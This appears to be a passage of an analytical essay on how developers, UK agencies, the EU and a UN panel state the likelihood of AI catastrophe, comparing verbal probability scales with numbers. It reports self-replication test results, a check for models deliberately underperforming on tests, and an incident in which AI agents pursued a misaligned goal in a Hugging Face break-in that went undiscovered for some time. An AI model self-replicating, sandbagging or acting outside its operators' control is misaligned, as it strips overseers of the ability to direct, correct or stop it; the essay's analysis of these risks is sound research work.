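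Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose the chance of misalignment was 50% at the start, that either of the "unlikely" arguments alone would reduce it to 20%, and that either of the "somewhat unlikely" ones would reduce it to 35%. Converting these to odds and multiplying gives

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.018,$$

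or a chance of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If the four arguments all depended on the same assumption, for example that Anthropic's tests would detect a misaligned model, the chance could stay near 20%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the same company trained the models, designed the experiments and ran the tests.

Anthropic also claims that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 65%, the chance of unmitigated harm is at most 0.7%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is at most 4.5%. Both readings are reasonable, but most people would not call a 4.5% chance of catastrophe low.

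### When models pass the tests meant to rule out danger

Anthropic used a set of difficult research tasks as "rule-out" tests for another danger, that AI might take over AI development or greatly accelerate it. A model that failed the tasks probably lacked the abilities this would require. Opus 5 beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic acknowledged that the tests no longer show that a model lacks these abilities.

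OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its own threshold, which requires a model to be able either to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. The main evidence that Opus 5 could not replace the staff was that they had used it extensively and it did not seem close to doing so. As evidence against dramatic acceleration, Anthropic cited internal measures, which did not show that AI had doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. It publishes only some of those measures, for competitive reasons.

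The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the tests are saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That is partly unfair, because weeks of daily use by experts may reveal more about a model than any benchmark. Replacing an entire research staff would also take so much capability that people working with the model would probably notice if it were close to doing so. The better objection is that outsiders can't repeat the observation or check how Anthropic collected it.

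Anthropic used both approaches for biological and chemical weapons. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it treated Opus 5 as able to do so. It judged Opus 5 to be below the threshold for new kinds of weapons, although the model did about as well on automated tests as Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model in this area. It based this judgment partly on a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while one run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none.

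This may be a real weakness, since both runs got stuck checking their own work. But three runs in total are very little evidence, and Anthropic ran no trials with people because it had already judged that Opus 5 was not more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic was more open about its doubts in September, when it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

### Self-replication in the Frontier AI Trends Report

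The UK government's AI Security Institute combines two years of test results on more than 30 leading systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report came out on 18 December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The government presents it as a picture of what frontier AI systems "can and cannot currently do" and plans to use it to inform policy. The institute tells readers not to treat it as a forecast, and most of it describes test scores.

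For self-replication, the institute reports test results as percentages but describes real-world likelihood in words. Its RepliBench test consists of 20 tasks that an AI system might have to do to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. Yet the institute judges that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

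It gives good reasons. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and remain there. Suppose a model's chances at four successive stages were 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. The average is 55%, but the chance of completing all four is

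$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \approx 4\%.$$

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a high average score doesn't imply a high chance of success.

The word "unlikely" is harder to interpret. Other parts of the British government use a yardstick on which it means a 25–35% chance. The institute probably meant something much lower, since that would be an alarming chance of an AI system copying itself across the internet. The institute also doesn't specify whether "unlikely" refers to one attempt or many. A system with a 4% chance per attempt would have almost a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, unless somebody noticed the failures and stopped it.

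The appendix's section on uncertainty explains how the institute calculated the standard errors of its test scores. It doesn't cover the step from a score to a real-world likelihood, where most of the uncertainty lies. This step is also missing in biology. People without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus when they used AI instead of the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute concludes that such capabilities "could lower barriers to misuse" but gives no estimate for this.

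The institute separates ability from tendency. It found no evidence that models try to replicate themselves without instructions. It also found no signs of models deliberately doing badly in tests in more than 2,700 transcripts, but added that they might be doing so in ways its monitor couldn't detect. These findings apply only to models released up to October 2025. The institute plans to publish regular editions, which should make it easier to see whether "unlikely" still applies.

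### The EU's rules on risk estimates

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, such as loss of control or AI-enabled cyber attacks.

Under the Code, a risk estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and it may take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The Code's examples include the single word "moderate" and a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Companies don't have to attach percentages to these words, so two developers could both report an "unlikely" loss of control when one means 0.1% and the other means 20%.

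The requirement still has some value. On a natural reading, "cannot rule out" would not satisfy it, because the phrase gives no estimate of probability, even in words. A developer that used the phrase to justify safeguards would also have to say how likely it thought the harm was. A rating such as "very low" could satisfy the requirement, although it combines probability and severity in one term. The EU could make these estimates more useful by asking each company to publish the probability range it means by each word.

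### Developers as judges of their own risk

Developers have much better evidence about their models than anyone else. They can, for example, test versions without safeguards and watch their own staff use a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute often can't retrain models for its tests and warns that it may underestimate what the models can do. An outside estimate based on less information could easily be worse than the developer's own.

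The developers also have a lot to gain from a favourable rating, and they choose the thresholds, design the tests, interpret the results and decide what to publish. They can change the thresholds too. The table of contents in Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These changes may be improvements, since early definitions are often poor, but they make ratings from different dates harder to compare.

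Which way a developer is likely to be biased depends on the claim. A high capability rating can be good publicity, but it also brings delays and restrictions. OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release because of its cyber capabilities, so its conclusion that the model is Critical is fairly credible. The claim that the remaining risk is small enough for release is much more convenient for the company and deserves more scrutiny. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was also an admission against its interest, but it disadvantaged the company less, since it released new models with both ratings.

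Outside reviewers have so far examined only parts of the argument. METR tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of AI research and development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested that model before release. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card again mentions outside findings in connection with AI research, but not with the "low" rating for misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute contributed tests to the alignment assessment of Opus 5, but testing a model's behaviour is different from judging whether the overall risk is "very low". Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is clearly not independent.

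Outside evaluators' reviews could be more useful if they included the evaluators' own probability estimates. Suppose Anthropic stated that "low" meant a chance of catastrophe below 1% over the next year, and METR, after seeing the same confidential evidence, estimated 3%. Readers would then know how far the two disagreed, and Anthropic would have to explain the difference, but could do so without publishing its trade secrets.

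## Why defined likelihood terms mostly stop at the near term

The agencies that define their likelihood terms seldom look more than about two years ahead, and they write mostly about cyber attacks, crime and elections. The table compares their reports with the others discussed so far and with the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created this panel in 2025 to assess the capabilities, opportunities and risks of AI. Its 40 members don't represent their governments.

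| Report | Defined scale | Period covered | Furthest date with a calibrated term | Wording for the most severe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, Annex B | Yardstick | To 2025 | 2025 | Generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks |
| UK discussion paper, *Frontier AI* | None in the paper | No fixed end | None | Loss of control is "hypothetical and hotly disputed" |
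| GO-Science, Annex A | Yardstick printed but not tied to the text | To 2030 | "Next few years", if the yardstick applies | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential risk |
| NCSC, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Yardstick | About two years each | 2028 | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" |
| CSE, 2025 | Its own chart | The 2025 election, and two years for some judgements | 2027 | Fundamental damage to the election's integrity is "very unlikely" |
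| National Risk Register, 2025 | Percentage bands for acute risks | None for AI | None for AI | AI is a chronic risk without a score |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026 | None | To 2030 in most forecasts | None | Loss of control has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" |
| UK AI Security Institute, Frontier AI Trends Report | None | Models released up to October 2025 | None | Self-replication is "currently unlikely to succeed" |
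| OpenAI's reports on its models | None | Around release | None | "Cannot rule out" a Critical capability |
| Anthropic's reports on its models | None | Not stated | None | Catastrophic risk is "very low" or "low" |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | None | No fixed end | None | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |

None of these reports attaches a calibrated term to an event with a deadline later than 2028. Annex B comes closest, judging that some increases in risk would "likely be felt beyond 2025", but it gives no end date. GO-Science also reports that many experts consider an existential risk from AI "highly unlikely", though it probably didn't mean the 10–20% that the yardstick assigns to that term.

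The most severe outcomes usually lack a calibrated term even when they are close, so distance in time can't be the whole explanation. Annex B gave no such term for AI-assisted biological attacks by 2025, and Anthropic gives no percentages for catastrophes caused by models that people already use. The clearest exception is the Canadian judgement about election integrity, where the probability range was so high that CSE may not have intended it. An explanation has to cover both the two-year limit and the reluctance to put a number on catastrophe at any date.

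### Reasons the reports give

The UK government limited Annex B to 2025 because AI was advancing quickly and researchers had no agreed way to measure it. A rough calculation supports that choice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the trend continues, the length will grow over two years by a factor of between

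$$2^{24/7} \approx 11 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{24/4} = 64.$$

The higher figure is about six times the lower one. Over seven years, the factors are

$$2^{84/7} = 4{,}096 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{84/4} \approx 2{,}100{,}000,$$

so the higher figure is 512 times the lower one. An analyst who is unsure only about the rate of progress can say something useful about AI in two years and very little about AI in seven. This explains the two-year limit well, but not why Anthropic has no percentages for its current models.

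AI catastrophes also have no track record from which to calculate a frequency, and the International AI Safety Report adds that researchers have few detailed models of how a loss of control would happen. Analysts can sometimes judge likelihood despite these gaps. The NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" when nobody had reported one, because its analysts could look at partly automated attacks and ask what was still missing. A similar approach is becoming possible for loss of control. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, on the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". One incident doesn't provide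 a frequency, but forecasters can now use a real case to estimate how often a similar failure would go further.

Long-term outcomes depend on what people decide to do, and GO-Science warned that forecasts may leave out new legislation. A forecast can also turn out wrong because it led governments to prevent the event. But cyber attacks depend on people's decisions too, and the agencies still forecast those. Climate scientists address the problem by making their likelihoods conditional. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged it "very likely" that the world in 2081–2100 would be 1.0–1.8°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century if emissions were very low, and 3.3–5.7°C warmer if they were very high. It gave no likelihood for either emissions path. CSE's forecasts were also conditional, since they assumed no imminent or direct armed conflict. An AI panel could estimate the chance of a catastrophe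 by 2050 under today's rules and under mandatory outside testing. If the estimates were 10% and 2%, the difference would be more useful to a government than any overall figure.

Disagreement among experts best explains the missing numbers on catastrophe, because no single term on any likelihood scale covers the range of their opinions. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, described three opinions about loss of control. Some experts considered it "implausible", some "likely to occur", and others "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity.

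Requiring authors to agree makes defined likelihood terms harder to use and leads to vaguer wording. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, said the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). If one member puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 30%, they can both agree that it "may" happen but not that it is "unlikely". They could still agree to report that their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%, so disagreement is a reason to avoid a single term but not to avoid numbers.

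### Reasons that outsiders infer

Under the formal rules, Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and so did the UN panel over its own. These rules don't support the idea that international reports avoid probabilities because many governments have to accept the text, and none of the reports in the table gives that reason.

The IPCC is an even better counterexample, because governments approve the summaries of its main reports line by line and the summaries are still full of calibrated terms. The British papers, which needed the approval of only one government, give no calibrated probability of an AI catastrophe either. Informal pressure could still matter, since governments' nominees comment on drafts and authors may soften a sentence before anyone objects. But no public evidence shows that this is why the numbers are missing.

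The other inference is that agencies use a scale because doing so is customary in intelligence work. A contributor to an online discussion among AI safety writers said the yardstick is common across the British government because civil servants often move between departments and national security bodies often review documents before publication. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the table. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, CSE is one, and Annex B drew on intelligence assessments. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs many researchers from AI companies and universities, published its trends report without a scale.

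House rules help explain which publishers use a defined likelihood scale, but they are much less useful for explaining why those publishers mostly apply it to the near term. Under the British standards, a judgement should include a timeframe, but the timeframe can be any length, so a judgement about 2050 would be allowed. A more likely reason intelligence agencies look two years ahead is that their readers can change defences and budgets in that time.

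### How much "remote chance" can cover

Even an agency that wanted to publish a long-term judgement would find the yardstick badly suited to catastrophes. Its lowest term, "remote chance", covers everything from 0% to 5%. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, would be

$$4\% \times £1{,}000\text{ billion} = £40\text{ billion}$$

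at a probability of 4%, and

$$0.01\% \times £1{,}000\text{ billion} = £0.1\text{ billion}$$

at a probability of 0.01%. The second loss is 400 times smaller, and an analyst would write "remote chance" for both. A measure that cost £1 billion and removed the whole risk would save 40 times its cost in the first case and a tenth of its cost in the second. An official who knew only the term couldn't tell whether to buy it.

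The yardstick is much more precise about probable events than improbable ones. The top of the range for "likely" is only 1.4 times the bottom, so two equally harmful events with that label have similar expected losses. This suits an agency whose readers mostly want to know what to prepare for first, but not the assessment of a harm so large that policy depends on whether its probability is one in 25 or one in 10,000.

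Defined likelihood terms are also harder to apply over long periods. A 0.1% chance each year is a "remote chance", but if the years are independent, the chance over 74 years is about 7%, which falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

The IPCC's scale would help a little, because it has a separate term for chances below 1%. The bands that British emergency planners use would help more, because the highest probability in each of the three middle bands is only five times the lowest. A scale for catastrophes could also define its bands by ratio and extend them to lower probabilities, with bands such as 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%.

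### The case for defined long-term terms

Writers on AI alignment forums, where people discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have discussed a proposal to standardise probability terms. In one exchange, a contributor was unsure whether the IPCC's scale or the yardstick was better for writing about AI safety, and advised writers to make clear which one they were using. Another contributor pointed to a third list, already used on a well-known blog, that has similar terms but sets different limits for their probability ranges.

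That advice would be easy to follow and would prevent much confusion. It doesn't help with the harder question of how likely catastrophe is, but people who study AI have already shown they are willing to answer that with numbers.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures predate the incidents and models of 2026, so the same people might now answer differently. They also come from people who agreed to take part, and expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone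 good at forecasting its effects on society.

The tournament's numerical estimates reveal a difference that verbal terms would hide. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', a difference that would matter to almost any decision about safeguards. Both figures fall under "remote chance" on the yardstick, and a report without a scale could describe both by writing that AI "may" cause extinction.

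Numbers would also let readers see when a panel changes its mind. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for a long time, but readers can compare a panel's yearly estimates. If a panel had put the chance of a severe loss of control by 2040 at 1–5% before the Hugging Face break-in and at 3–10% afterwards, governments would know roughly how much the incident had changed its members' views. If both reports used only "may", governments would have to guess. A panel could also break a long forecast into steps with nearer deadlines, such as whether AI agents will copy themselves to outside computers without permission by 2028, so that people could check its record sooner.

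### False precision, anchoring and averages

The main objection is that a figure such as 5% looks like a measurement but may be little more than a vague feeling. The 2023 survey gives this some support. AI Impacts asked another group of its respondents a slightly different question, about the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer was 10%, even though inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could have that result and so can't be more probable than all of them together. The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers more than the logical relation between them did.

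The form of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was a few per cent. When it gave others examples of very rare events and asked for odds, their median answer was less than one in a million. The effect may be smaller for experts, who are more used to small probabilities, but these results are a good reason to distrust any single survey figure.

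Supporters of numbers can reply that vague words don't remove this problem, because someone who thinks "a few per cent" and someone who thinks "one in a million" can both read "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" as agreeing with them. A panel can also print a range and state that it has low confidence in it. Critics can fairly answer that if the honest range runs from 0.01% to 30%, no calibrated term would fit, because the range includes almost all of "remote chance", all of "highly unlikely" and half of "unlikely". That is a reason not to extend the seven terms to catastrophe, but a panel could still publish the range.

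Critics also worry about anchoring, the tendency to keep estimates close to the first number one hears. If an official panel published 5%, journalists would repeat it without the range, and forecasters in later surveys might adjust it slightly instead of making their own estimates from scratch. But if the panel publishes no figure, readers still anchor on whichever survey or interview they saw first. A panel can also limit anchoring among its members by collecting their estimates before they see one another's. This protects only the first edition, because everyone has seen the published figure by the second, so the panel would be wise to ask some new people each time.

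Averages cause a different problem, because they can hide disagreement and because the result depends on the method. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 30%, the ordinary mean is about 15%, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70}} \approx 0.021,$$

or a chance of about 2%. None of the experts believes either figure, and a government could reach opposite decisions depending on which one it was given.

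This is a strong argument against publishing only an average, but a weak one against asking for estimates, since nobody can see how far experts disagree, or why, until they have given some. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters estimated AI's effect on US productivity growth. The economists' median was 1.2 percentage points a year by 2030, and 1.9–2.0 in a scenario with rapid AI progress. The estimates showed that most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario, so they differed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI and much less about how fast AI would advance.

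The same method would work for catastrophe. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a severe loss of control if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid, and a panel could publish the spread of estimates for each case. This would fully answer the objection about averages and partly answer the one about false precision. Anchoring would still be a problem, but a smaller one than leaving governments to guess.

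### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel is the body best placed to set a common standard, because it has a mandate for regular assessments and a readership of 193 member states. The United Nations University (2025) notes that people have often compared the panel to the IPCC. Unlike the IPCC's reports, the panel's preliminary report defines no scale for likelihood or confidence, and the panel hasn't publicly announced that it will adopt one.

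The report's statements about loss of control mostly indicate whether the risk rises or falls, but not how high it is. The risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and using AI to write AI developers' code "increases the likelihood" of such a loss. Either statement could describe a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%. The panel also sorts future developments into short, medium and long term without defining those terms in years. "Self-improving agents" are in the long-term group, which a reader could take to mean 2030 or 2060.

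In a section on evidence gaps, the panel lists areas in which it can't yet "draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the use of chemical and biological technologies by terrorists and other non-state groups. The panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". By separating a trend that studies have found from a danger that nobody has measured, the panel gives readers much of what a confidence rating would. The section doesn't include loss of control, although the panel writes elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

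Lack of time was probably one reason for the missing scale. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, the members had never worked together, were appointed in February, and wrote the report in about a month and a half. Agreeing on a term for each finding would have taken the 40 members much longer than copying the IPCC's table.

In the United Nations (2026) press release for the report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This is close to the developers' "cannot rule out". It is a reasonable warning to anyone who assumes that AI has been proved safe, but the same is true of many technologies, and it gives governments no way to compare this danger with others.

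In September, the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of why more capable systems may be harder to control. Better planning reduces a system's accidental mistakes, but it also helps the system achieve a goal its users don't want, if it is pursuing one. According to the United Nations, the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This position is consistent with either a 1% or a 40% chance of a severe loss of control.

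The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the break-in arguably met the broader definition, given how long OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done. Anyone who publishes a probability of loss of control will first have to choose between the two definitions.

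The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. If it includes probabilities of catastrophe, they will cover only part of the danger, because the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's mandate.
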